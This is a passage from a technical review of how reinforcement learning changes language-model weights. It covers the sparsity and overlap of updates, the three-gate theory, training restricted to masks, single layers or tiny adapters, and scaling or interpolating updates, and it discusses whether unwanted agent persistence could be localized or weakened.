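| Feed-forward, down | 5.0% | – | about 62% |

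The value matrix ranks first in all three columns, but the output matrix ranks second in two and last in the third. *PRISM* itself contains exceptions to the claim about value and output matrices. Nemotron-H combines a few attention layers with many Mamba layers, which carry information along the text in a running state. In this model, the small convolution weights in the Mamba layers changed most, at 17.4%, while the weights that control how the state decays did not change. Runwal and colleagues also measured the overall size of the change in Granite and found that the feed-forward matrices changed about twice as much as the attention matrices, relative to their starting size.

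The evidence for agreement across depth is good, but there is no reliable ranking of modules. Establishing one would require repeating the same run with several seeds and measuring the changes in more than one way.

The choice of threshold affects the totals just as much. Runwal and colleagues say RL changes about 5% of the weights, which is the figure at the 1% threshold. At 0.1%, which for bf16 weights amounts to an exact comparison, 17.7% of Granite's weights had changed. More than two thirds of those had moved by less than 1%, or one or two bf16 grid values. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a stricter threshold, counting a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix's weights, and finds no changes after 200 steps of full RL training in a 14-billion-parameter model. If that standard deviation were 0.02, a weight would have to move 0.0002, or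 200 steps of 10⁻⁶ all in the same direction.

### When the changes happen, and from what start

Most of the weight movement in *PRISM* came in the first 200 to 400 of about 1,000 steps. In Nemotron-H's attention layers, the distance from the starting weights had reached 80% of its final value by step 400. The learning rate in these runs fell steadily towards zero. With that schedule, weights that always moved in one direction would cover 64% of their final distance by step 400, and weights that moved at random would cover about 89%. The measured 80% lies between the two, so the schedule can explain it without a special early phase of learning.

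Runwal and colleagues ran RL both on pretrained models and on models that had first gone through mid-training, an extra stage on about 27 billion tokens of selected text, much of it mathematics, code and science. In every module, RL changed a similar share of the weights with or without mid-training. In Granite, for instance, 5.7% of the value weights moved by more than 1% with mid-training and 7.5% without it. But RL improved performance much more after mid-training. It raised Granite's average score on six reasoning benchmarks from 29.5 to 41.8, while without mid-training the model's scores on the AIME mathematics competition stayed near zero.

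Two runs can therefore have almost the same profile across modules even when the model learned a great deal in one and very little in the other. The profile seems to come largely from the training procedure and the architecture, and a developer could not tell from it what the model had learned.

### Do separate runs change the same weights?

A finer comparison looks at individual positions. If run 1 changes the set of weights I₁ and run 2 changes I₂, Mukherjee and colleagues define the overlap as

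o₁ = |I₁ ∩ I₂| / |I₁|

which is the share of run 1's changed weights that run 2 also changed. The overlap o₂ divides by |I₂| instead. If each run picked its positions at random, o₁ would equal the share of all weights that run 2 changed.

| What differed between the runs | Overlap o₁ (chance) | Overlap o₂ (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
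| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

All the overlaps are well above chance, even in the last row, which compares a DPO run with a PRIME run. But the first two rows compare DPO runs only, so just one of the three comparisons includes a model that learned from its own answers.

Zhu and colleagues filled that gap by comparing the five models trained by RL from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base, on different data and with different algorithms. They measured the overlap between runs with the Jaccard score, which is the number of weights that both runs changed divided by the number that at least one of them changed. In the 13th block, the score averaged between 0.55 and 0.60 depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. For a typical matrix, with a score of 0.58 against 0.43 by chance, about 73% of the weights that one run changed had also changed in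 another, where chance would give 60%.

Chance is a weak baseline here, since rounding makes small weights much easier to change. Suppose half the weights in a matrix are small and half are large, and every run changes 90% of the small ones and 30% of the large ones. Each run then changes 60% of the matrix, but two runs that pick at random within each half will share 75% of their changed weights, slightly more than Zhu and colleagues observed. The proportions are invented, but they show that weight size alone could produce the whole effect. A better baseline would shuffle positions only among weights of similar size.

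Zhu and colleagues mapped how many of the five runs had changed each weight and saw stripes along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the output matrix. The stripes follow the internal coordinates of the attention heads, so changes concentrate on certain coordinates in certain heads across runs. During one run, the same peaks were visible at steps 240, 720 and 1,200, even as the total number of changed weights grew. Llama and Mistral models also had stripes. Rows of unusually small weights would produce stripes too, so weight size remains a possible cause, but only if it varies by row and not just from weight to weight.

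Runs that change the same positions may still learn different things. Wu and colleagues compared the updates within two pairs of RL-trained models, each pair trained from a common base. The cosine similarity was close to zero in nearly every layer, so the runs moved the weights in unrelated directions. They could still have learned something in common, because random drift in millions of weights would hide a shared change from this measure. RL also does not appear to need these particular positions, since *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports successful training on random sets of weights that hardly overlapped. The recurring positions are better understood as the weights that are easiest to change than as the weights a skill requires.

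### Training on the model's own text

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small number of changes mainly to the text the model learns from. To test this, they separated the effect of the text from the effect of the algorithm. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model writes many answers, a filter keeps the correct ones, and ordinary SFT trains the model to imitate them. This left 91.2% of a Qwen model's weights unchanged, even though it uses SFT. A version that repeats the cycle of writing and filtering left 69.4% unchanged. Preference training with DPO left only about 7% unchanged when the model had not first been fine-tuned on similar data. When it had, DPO left 81.4% of a Llama-based model's weights unchanged.

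There is a mathematical reason to expect this. When a model raises the probability of one answer it must lower that of others, and if the answers are samples from the model itself, these pushes cancel exactly on average:

E[∇ log π(y)] = 0, for y drawn from π

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y, and ∇ log π(y) is the change in the weights that would raise it fastest. Only the reward, or the filter, breaks the balance by giving some answers more weight than others. Text from another source has no such balance, so it keeps pushing the weights towards the other writer's habits until the model has picked them up. Small steps survive rounding when they persist in one direction, as these do.

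*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) finds that on-policy distillation also produces sparse updates. In this method, the model writes its own text and a teacher model supplies a target for every token, which provides far more information than one reward per answer. Scarce feedback therefore can't be the main reason for the sparsity.

The tests by Mukherjee and colleagues compare different model families, and some of the models are public releases with their own training settings, so learning rate and run length could account for part of the gap between 91% and 7%. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. By contrast, the explicit penalty for drifting from the base model had little effect in their GRPO runs.

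### The three-gate theory

On-policy text may explain why the changes are small, but not why they recur in the same places. Zhu and colleagues propose an explanation with three parts, which they call gates.

The first gate limits how far one step can go. RL aims at a reweighted version of the model's present behavior, in which answers with high rewards become more likely, and many algorithms also clip any step that changes a token's probability by more than a set ratio. Each step therefore changes the output probabilities only a little. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Zhu and colleagues show that if a step changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most K, then for small K the weights can move by no more than about

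‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K / μ)

In this formula, Δ is the change to the weights from a single step, not the whole update, and ‖Δ‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. Moving the weights in some directions alters the outputs a lot, and in others hardly at all. The Fisher information matrix F measures this sensitivity, and μ is the lowest sensitivity among the directions that the step uses.

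For small steps, the KL divergence is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, which is half the squared length of the step with each direction weighted by its sensitivity. No direction has a sensitivity below μ, so this is at least ½μ‖Δ‖². Since the KL divergence can be at most K, ½μ‖Δ‖² ≤ K, and therefore ‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ). With K = 0.00005 and μ = 1, the step can be at most 0.01 long. With the same K and μ = 0.0001, it can be a hundred times longer.

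That last case is a weakness of the bound, because a large network probably has many directions that barely affect its outputs. If a step uses any of them, μ is close to zero and the bound allows a step of almost any size. The bound also applies to each step separately, so the permitted distances add up over a long run. Zhu and colleagues observed the KL divergence from the base model growing steadily in a run without an explicit penalty.

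The second gate is supposed to determine where the limited step goes. A matrix can be broken down into singular directions, each with a singular value that gives its strength, and the strongest are called the principal directions. Two standard theorems limit how much a small change to the matrix can alter these values and directions. No singular value can shift by more than the largest singular value of the change. The principal directions can rotate, but the sine of the angle is at most that same value divided by the gap between the smallest principal singular value and the next one down. Zhu and colleagues infer that RL steps tend to preserve the pretrained structure and move in directions to which the model is less sensitive.

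The third gate is bf16 rounding, which hides the smallest of the resulting changes.

The second gate is the least well supported of the three. Limiting the length of a step does not determine its direction. If anything, an ordinary gradient tends to be largest in the directions to which the outputs are most sensitive, though Adam's rescaling complicates this. The theorems also hold for any small change, whatever training produced it.

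The main evidence that RL avoids the principal directions comes from three comparisons with SFT. Zhu and colleagues found that RL left the singular values almost identical and barely rotated the principal directions, while SFT altered both much more. But SFT updates are usually far larger. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, SFT needed a learning rate about 50 times higher than GRPO, and its normalized changes ranged from 0.04 to 0.07, around 40 to 50 times those of GRPO. A comparison at equal update size would be needed to show that RL avoids the principal directions for some reason other than its smaller updates.

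### Does RL avoid the principal weights?

Measuring sensitivity directly takes too much compute in a model that writes long answers, so Zhu and colleagues used a proxy. They rebuilt each matrix using only its strongest singular directions and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". Earlier work had found that disturbing these weights sharply damages reasoning. The weights that RL changed overlapped with the principal weights less than expected by chance in layer after layer, and with the smallest weights more than expected by chance.

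These two findings may reflect the same effect. An entry that is large in the rebuilt matrix is usually large in the original matrix too, and large weights need many more steps to reach the next bf16 value. Rounding alone would therefore make the changes appear to avoid principal weights. When Zhu and colleagues left out the principal weights that happened to be small, the overlap fell further, as the rounding explanation predicts, because small weights change more easily. Comparing principal and other weights of the same size, or repeating the count on the 32-bit master copy, would separate the effect of rounding from actual avoidance of principal weights.

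### Rotating a layer without changing what it computes

Zhu and colleagues also tried to test the second gate by intervention. They took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rewrote the attention weights in two layers without changing the layers' outputs. One method rotates the value matrix and applies a matching rotation to the output matrix, so the two cancel. The other reorders the attention heads without changing what each head computes. They used both methods on layer 20 and rotation alone on layer 25, trained the altered model with RL, and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an unaltered run. Overlap fell to chance in the two rewritten layers and stayed high in the rest. Zhu and colleagues call this result strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry steers the updates.

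The experiment shows that the recurring positions depend on a layer's particular weight values. If the data or the layer's place in the network determined the positions, the overlap would have survived rewriting the layer. The effect is also local, since rewriting one layer did not disturb the pattern in others.

The overlap in the rewritten layers could be low even if RL made the same change there, so low overlap isn't evidence of a different one. Suppose RL always adjusts the same attention head. Reordering moves that head's weights to different rows, so a comparison by row number finds little overlap even if the adjustment is identical. One would first have to map the positions back, and the method description doesn't include this step. Rotation blurs the comparison further because each new weight is a mixture of several old ones, so a change to one old coordinate becomes a small change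 to many new ones.

Rotation also changes which weights are small. For example, suppose two neighboring coordinates of a head have weights of 0.020 and 0.001. If each weight moves by 10⁻⁶ per step, their stored values change after about 61 and 4 steps. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives 0.0148 and −0.0134, which each need about 31 steps. The layer still computes the same thing, but neither weight now changes as easily as the smaller one did.

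The geometric theory predicts the loss of overlap, but plain relabeling and rounding would also produce it. The test also leaves the supposed cause partly in place, because rotating a matrix preserves its singular values and turns its principal directions along with it. A more informative test would rotate the finished update back into the original coordinates and compare it with the update from the unaltered run. Training two separate runs from the same rotated model would also show whether a new set of shared positions appears.

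### Models trained as agents

Most of this evidence comes from models trained to answer mathematics or programming questions. Zhu and colleagues also examined six models trained with RL as agents, on tasks such as searching the web, repairing software, shopping on a simulated website and planning tool use. They report the same pattern in all six: the singular values were nearly identical to the base model's, the principal directions had rotated only slightly, and the changes fell mostly outside the bands of principal weights. Two Llama models trained on preferences with DPO and SimPO gave similar results.

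The detailed maps come from a few example layers, and the objections about update size and weight size also apply to agents. Agent training does not always produce sparse updates. Wu and colleagues describe the updates of the RL-trained agents in another group's study as relatively dense, like those of SFT models.

If the signature holds generally, it is of limited use for finding agentic dispositions. A model trained to pursue a goal through dozens of web pages and a model trained to solve equations would look alike by these measures, so whatever makes the first model persistent must lie in the content of the changes, not their overall distribution.

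## Can training be confined to a small part of the network?

Training can be confined to a small part of the network, at least in the small and medium-sized models that researchers have tested. RL has come close to matching full training when it could change only a random 1% of the weights, one middle layer, or a few hundred added numbers. These restrictions have little in common, so the success of any one of them is weak evidence of where ordinary RL stores what a model learns.

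### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues took their restriction from a finished run, and let a second run change only the weights that the first had changed. To freeze the rest, they used a mask m, with a 1 for every changed weight and a 0 for every other. At each step the software computed the gradient g for all the weights and multiplied it, entry by entry, by the mask:

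g_masked = m ⊙ g

The data, settings and number of updates were the same in both runs.

The team tested this once with DPO and once with PRIME, each time comparing a fully trained model with a masked one, in which only some of the weights could change. At the usual tolerance of 10⁻⁵, 94.0% of the weights matched between the two DPO models and 90.5% between the two PRIME models. These figures overstate the similarity, because every frozen weight matches automatically. In the masked PRIME run, only a little over a fifth of the weights could change, and 9.5% of all weights differed between the two models, so more than 40% of the retrained weights did not match.

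All the weights matched to within 10⁻⁴. But a weight drifting randomly in steps of 10⁻⁶ typically moves only about half that distance in 3,000 steps, so even the base model might look almost identical to the trained one at this tolerance.

The test scores are better evidence. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the masked PRIME model scored 72.2% and the fully trained one 69.8%. Most of the gain came from the hardest problems, where the masked model scored 45.5% and the full one 40.3%. The overall difference of 12 problems could be luck, so the safest conclusion is that freezing the other weights did no harm. The result was similar for DPO, where the masked model averaged 41.9% on five reasoning tests and the full one 40.3%.

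The experiment can't show that the marked weights are special. That takes a comparison with masks chosen some other way.

### Choosing the weights before training

Zhu and colleagues built four masks from the base model alone, without any trial run. Each mask let training change only certain weights. The first freed the principal weights, which are the entries that are largest when a matrix is rebuilt from its strongest singular directions. The second freed all the other weights, the third freed the weights of smallest magnitude, and the fourth freed every weight that was either non-principal or small. For comparison, they also drew a random mask that freed as many weights in each layer as the fourth one did. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained with SFT, and the scores below are averages over four mathematics tests.

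| Weights that RL could change | Share of weights | Score at 320 steps | Score at 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score at both points in training. Training only the non-principal and small weights came within 0.2 points of full training by step 500 and beat training a random set of the same size by 1.5 points. The principal-only run's output probabilities also moved away from the base model's most slowly, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that RL cannot make good use of principal weights.

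A simpler explanation is rounding, which hides small changes to large weights. Principal weights are mostly large, so the principal-only run would make slow progress at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ even if those weights were as useful as the others. The scores fit this explanation, since the principal-only run took 500 steps to reach the score that the non-principal run reached in 320. Repeating the principal-only run at a higher learning rate would help distinguish the two explanations.

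### A random 1% of the weights

The learning rate matters a great deal when most of the network is frozen. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using random masks that left 1% of each matrix trainable and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the rate for full training. It tested 20 masks, any two of which had almost no weights in common. With each mask, nearly every run matched or beat full training on mathematics problems and on a task that involved sorting names alphabetically.

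A toy calculation shows why a random sample of weights can be enough. Suppose a million weights affect an answer equally, and improving it requires their changes to add up to 1. Moving all of them by 10⁻⁶ achieves this, and so does moving any 10,000 of them by 10⁻⁴. The paper's theory generalizes this. It assumes that a model's outputs respond strongly to only a few directions of weight change, and that each of those directions is spread thinly over the whole network. Under these assumptions, a large enough random sample of weights can reproduce almost any useful change.

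The measured gradients suggest that about 44 such directions matter in the smaller model. The theory explains why the choice of weights matters so little, but it doesn't predict how many are needed. With 44 directions, training a few hundred weights might be enough, but performance held up only down to about 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%, which is still 49,000 weights in that model.

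Random masks also caused more runs to collapse than full training did. The runs lasted only 100 to 150 steps, and tasks that require long sequences of actions may need more trainable weights.

Training almost any sample of weights seems to be enough with a suitable learning rate, so the success of the finished run's mask does not show that those particular weights are necessary.

### One layer at a time

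Random masks leave some weights free in every layer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, tried the opposite restriction and trained a single transformer layer while the rest of the network stayed frozen. They measured the result as "layer contribution", the fraction of full RL's improvement that one layer recovers when it is trained alone:

layer contribution = (score with only that layer trained − base score) / (score after full RL − base score)

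Suppose a base model solves 40% of a set of problems and full RL raises this to 60%. If training only layer 12 raises it to 57%, that recovers 17 of the 20 percentage points, so the layer contribution is 0.85. If training only layer 1 raises it to 44%, the contribution is 0.2. A contribution above 1 means that training that layer alone improved the model more than full RL did.

The experiments covered seven Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, three algorithms (GRPO and two of its variants, GiGPO and Dr. GRPO), and tasks in mathematics, programming and agentic decision-making. Training a single layer could recover most of the improvement from full RL, and sometimes exceeded it. The best layers to train were in the middle of the network, while those near the input and output recovered much less. The ranking of layers was similar across tasks, algorithms and model families.

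The low values at the two ends match a result in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. Training a random 1% of the weights worked better than training only the first layer or only the last layer, on every task and model tested. That comparison did not include a middle layer.

One plausible reason for the advantage of middle layers is their position in the order of computation. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, and its output can affect only the layers after it. A middle layer has earlier results to use and later layers to develop what it adds, while the first layer has little to work with and the last has no layers after it.

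This reason isn't specific to RL, so it should also apply to SFT. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that it does. The middle layers, between 20% and 80% of the way through the network, were stable during SFT, while the final layers were highly sensitive. Training only a middle block gave scores up to 10.2% higher on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, than a standard method that adapts the whole network. Middle layers therefore seem to be a good place to train a transformer with either RL or SFT.

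*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) also found the largest changes in the middle layers, in this case by comparing the vectors inside a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model over the course of GRPO training on a turn-based game. The vectors changed most around layer 12 and comparatively little in early and late layers. Around layer 12, they came to track progress through the game, while a statistic for how strongly they separated by turn number fell from 5,285 to 316. However, a vector at layer 12 depends on the weights of every earlier layer, so the most important weight changes may not be where the vectors change most.

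The stable ranking of layers by contribution suggests that an agent can learn a long task through the same middle layers as a model learning mathematics. But layer contribution measures only the task score, so the ranking doesn't show which layers affect dispositions such as persistence.

### Adapters with very few numbers

Training can also leave every original weight frozen and adjust a small set of added numbers, called an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

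W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, the smallest setting, A is a single column and B is a single row. Training then adjusts only 8,192 numbers, but the product AB can change every weight in W.

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) showed early on, in *Tina*, that such training could be cheap. They applied RL with LoRA to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reached results competitive with full RL from the same starting point. Their best model solved 43.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and cost about $9 to train and evaluate.

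Later in 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reported that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in RL even at low ranks. Adapting only the attention matrices worked less well than adapting all the weight matrices, even when the attention adapters had as many parameters. The report also found that LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, which again shows that a smaller set of trainable parameters has to change more.

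The success of rank-1 updates is surprising because full RL produces updates of nearly full rank. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in it, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that the average rank in four trained models was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. But scattered small changes are enough to give a matrix nearly full rank, so most of those directions may have little effect on behavior.

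Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the adapter much further. They started from LoRA-XS, an existing method that takes the r strongest singular directions of W and trains only a small r × r matrix R to recombine them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

Here U and V contain those directions, Σ contains their strengths, and all three stay fixed. At rank 1, R is a single number, so training can only strengthen or weaken the strongest direction in each matrix. The paper's own method, TinyLoRA, builds R from fixed random matrices and a few trainable numbers. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, and in the limit a single number controls changes throughout the network.

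The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests after GRPO on two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one trained to follow instructions and one specialized in mathematics.

| Numbers trained | Instruction-following model | Mathematics model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

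In the instruction-following model, training 13 parameters recovered about two thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 recovered 87%. In the mathematics model, training 196 recovered only 29%. The scores for no training and full training come from another group's paper, so differences in testing could account for part of the gaps between those scores and the ones from training a few parameters.

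The paper's title refers to a model that scored 91% on GSM8K after training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The size of the improvement is less clear. Morris and colleagues give a starting score of 76%, which makes the gain 15 points, but their results table lists 88.2% for the same model before training, which makes it less than 4.

SFT gained much less from adapters of this size. With 120 trained numbers, SFT reached 84% on GSM8K, compared with 95% for RL. Morris and colleagues explain the difference by how much information the model has to absorb under each method. An SFT example contains a whole solution, and the model is trained to reproduce its wording as well as its reasoning. In RL, the model writes its own text, and a right-or-wrong reward adds at most one bit of information per answer. A few numbers may be enough to store what the model learns from these rewards, especially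 if it can already solve many of the problems.

RL can learn along principal directions: it worked well with LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA, which can make changes only within the strongest singular directions. Training this way may be less stable at high learning rates, though. Zhu and colleagues tested PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the principal directions, and found that it often collapsed at higher learning rates and gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA.

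Training only a few values can still change the whole network. When 196 values are trained in the 7-billion-parameter model, each of the seven large matrices in each of its 28 layers has its own. When only 13 are trained, matrices in different layers have to share values.

### Evidence that every layer matters

If training one middle layer can produce most of the improvement, a developer might save memory by giving middle layers large adapters and the others small ones. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (Sawant, 2026) tested this with GRPO on GSM8K, using a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. In the first run, every layer had LoRA adapters of rank 32, and Sawant added up the size of the gradients in each layer. The total was spread almost evenly across the layers. The layer with the largest gradients had 4.68% of the total, the layer with the smallest had 2.15%, and the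 top 30% of layers had 35.7%. Earlier work on SFT had found more than 80% in the top 30%.

Sawant then trained the model with ranks proportional to these gradients, and again with those ranks shuffled randomly among the layers. Another run kept the proportions but cut the total rank by 30%.

| Adapters | Numbers trained | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.0% |
| Equal ranks | 36.9 million | 74.5% |
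| Ranks in proportion to gradients | 36.9 million | 70.0% |
| Unequal ranks, shuffled | 36.9 million | 67.5% |
| In proportion, total cut by 30% | 25.8 million | 65.0% |

Sawant concludes that even the less active layers need their capacity. The scores support this only weakly, because each comes from one run and 200 test problems, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Equal ranks beat proportional ranks by nine problems, or 4.5 points, and rewards during training were almost the same in all four runs.

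Results for tiny adapters also make a shortage of capacity an unlikely explanation. The last run trained 25.8 million parameters and scored no better than the untrained model, while Morris and colleagues improved somewhat larger models by training fewer than 20 parameters. Morris and colleagues tried several learning rates at each adapter size, whereas Sawant used one rate throughout, so poor tuning or chance seems more likely.

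Sawant also found that layers with larger adapters received a larger share of the gradient, even when the ranks were random, and described this as a feedback loop. Adapter size alone may explain much of the effect. If every entry of an adapter has a gradient of similar size, the length of the whole gradient grows with the square root of the number of entries. Layer 10 received 3.93% of the gradient at rank 32, so at rank 16 it should receive about 3.93% × √(16/32), or 2.8%, close to the measured 2.85%. The same rule predicts 5.1% for layer 18 at rank 40, where the measured share was 5.12%. For layer 1 at rank 48, it predicts 3.8%, but the measured share was 4.21%. The gradient in an adapter thus depends heavily on the adapter's size, which makes it a poor guide to how much a layer matters.

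The near-even signal with equal adapters is more convincing because it stayed stable over the run and agrees with the finding that full RL changes nearly every layer to a similar degree.

### Where training can work and where it does work

Training a single layer can be enough even when all layers receive similar gradients. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so many layers can supply the same correction. Suppose a right answer requires moving the final vector 1 unit in some direction, and any of 28 layers can do this. When all the layers train together, they receive similar gradients, and each might supply about 0.036 units. When only layer 14 can change, it keeps changing until it supplies the whole unit, so both models give the right answer.

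Restoring layer 14 to its base weights would remove the entire correction from the second model but under 4% of it from the first. Every layer in this toy network would have a layer contribution of 1, so the contributions would add up to 28. The measure describes how much a layer can achieve when it is the only one trained, which differs from its share of the effect in a model that went through ordinary training.

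Layers in real models are not fully interchangeable, so their contributions differ. Even so, models that perform alike can have quite different weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared weight matrices after LoRA and after full fine-tuning. The matrices had very different singular-value structures, although LoRA often performs as well as full fine-tuning. A LoRA adapter's success therefore doesn't show how full fine-tuning would have changed the same matrices.

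Finding where full training put a behavior therefore still requires restoring parts of the fully trained model. A developer who controls the training could avoid this search by training only one layer, since the whole update would then be in that layer. But this would not separate skill from disposition. If RL taught the model both to solve a task and to pursue it too stubbornly, both changes would be in the same layer, and restoring that layer would remove them together.

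## What happens when the whole update is scaled up or down?

Uniform interpolation, which multiplies the whole update by one number α, is the baseline for any method that targets particular layers or modules. Almost any α below 1 will weaken an unwanted tendency somewhat, so a targeted method must weaken it more than the best uniform α does at the same level of remaining skill.

### Why the models in between usually work

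Averaging weights is older than today's language models. In their survey of earlier work, Zheng and colleagues list a 2018 method that averages checkpoints from one training run, and a 2020 finding that error often stays low along the straight line between the weights of two vision networks trained from the same initialization. They also list "task arithmetic", from 2023, which treats the difference between two models' weights as a direction for editing behavior.

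A likely reason such mixtures work is that fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. For small enough moves, the scores z that a model gives to possible next tokens change roughly in proportion to α:

z(α) ≈ z_base + α (z_RL − z_base)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the first has a probability of 10% in the base model and 60% after RL. Under this formula, its probability is 29% at α = 0.5 and 85% at α = 1.5. The approximation gets worse as α moves further outside the range from 0 to 1, and far outside that range the model may not produce sensible text.

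Small changes also compound over a long task. Suppose an agent decides 50 times whether to continue, and RL raises its chance of continuing from 90% to 99% each time. Its chance of continuing through all 50 decisions rises from 0.5% to 61%. At α = 0.5, the chance per decision is 96.8%, but the chance of reaching the end is 19%. Halving the update would remove about two thirds of the added persistence, and a skill that depends on 50 correct steps could decline in the same way.

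### Moving back towards the base model

RLHF can weaken skills a model already had, a loss that Lin and colleagues call the alignment tax. They found that moving the weights back towards the base model's recovers some of those skills but lowers the reward somewhat.

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often leaves less to recover. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained five pretrained Qwen models on mathematics, once with RLVR and once with SFT, then scaled each update below and above full strength (α = 1). The table shows average scores at full strength for two of the models, on five mathematics tests and seven tests of other skills.

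| Model | Mathematics | Other skills |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | 26.1 | 49.8 |
| after RLVR | 32.6 | 50.1 |
| after SFT | 35.9 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, pretrained | 31.3 | 51.4 |
| after RLVR | 45.4 | 52.1 |
| after SFT | 47.3 | 48.5 |

Moving an SFT model's weights part of the way back toward the base model could improve both its mathematics and its other skills. For RLVR models, the values of α that improved both were above 1, meaning the update was scaled up, and even then other skills stayed close to the base model's level.

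Part of this contrast comes from the size of the updates. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports that SFT updates are about 30 times as large as RLVR updates, so raising α from 1 to 1.1 for SFT moves the weights about as far as raising it from 1 to 4 for RLVR.

RL sometimes damages other skills. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm and had already been through SFT and GRPO. They used GRPO again to train a 256-parameter adapter that made the robot carry objects higher in two tasks. At full strength, the adapter made the robot carry objects 65 mm higher, but the success rate on eight other tasks fell from 96% to 54%. At α = 0.6, the robot carried objects 32 mm higher, and success on the other tasks rose to 93%. The added height shrank roughly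 in proportion to α, while most of the damage disappeared.

A developer who wants to make a model less goal-directed needs that tendency to fall faster than the skill does. The robot experiment doesn't test this, but it does show how to compare adapters fairly. Tcheng and Zhu scaled each adapter until it reached a fixed success rate on the other tasks, then compared carrying heights. At full strength, an adapter trained by evolutionary search scored about twice as high for carrying height as the GRPO adapter of the same size (5.78 against 2.93). With both scaled to 90% success on the other tasks, the evolutionary-search adapter scored only about a quarter as high as the GRPO adapter (0.45 against 1.65).

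### A line between two rewards

The models that Zheng and colleagues trained with lenient and strict programming rewards give the clearest case of a disposition that varies along a straight line. Each reward accepted a program if it passed every test whose input was shorter than 10^k characters. The team trained separate models with k from 2 to 6, and another whose programs had to pass all the tests. They used a 32-billion-parameter model in three settings: reasoning alone, reasoning with a Python tool, and agentic coding, in which the model could run commands in a terminal for up to 72 turns. They repeated the reasoning-alone experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model.

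With three random seeds per reward, the 32B reasoning models trained on test inputs of up to 1,000 characters ran out of time or memory on 17.3% of their attempts at hard problems, compared with 8.7% for models trained on all the tests. They gave wrong answers or crashed on 37.5% of those attempts, compared with 49.0% for the models trained on all the tests. Over the whole benchmark, the two groups solved 61.7% and 61.6% of problems, respectively.

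The team then mixed a lenient model with a strict one:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_lenient + α θ_strict

As α rose from 0 to 1, failures gradually shifted from slow programs to wrong answers, and the mixtures matched the tradeoff seen in the separately trained models. The trend continued when α was extrapolated below 0 and above 1. In the tool-use setting, the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly constant from α = −0.5 to α = 1.5. Outside that range, it dropped, mostly because the models used up their token allowance without producing a readable program. The trend was cleanest in agentic coding. With reasoning alone, it was more scattered and broke down sooner. The 7B model broke down with less extrapolation than the 32B model.

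Extrapolation also made working programs faster. On 141 problems that both the strict model and the α = 2 model solved, the α = 2 model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on average. On problems where the strict model's program took more than a second, they ran 1.30 times as fast. A judge model attributed 48% of the improvements it examined to better algorithms or data structures. Although the solve rate was flat, 47% of hard problems were solvable at some values of α but not at others.

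Both ends of this line are RL models, so it is not a path from a base model to its RL-trained version. Writing each endpoint as the shared SFT model plus its own update makes the difference visible:

θ(α) = θ_SFT + (1 − α) Δ_lenient + α Δ_strict

Because the two coefficients always add up to 1, anything the two updates have in common stays at full strength at every α, and only their differences grow or shrink. The shared part probably includes much of the programming skill, which would explain why the solve rate barely moves. Because the shared part never shrinks, the experiment does not show what halving a single RL update would do.

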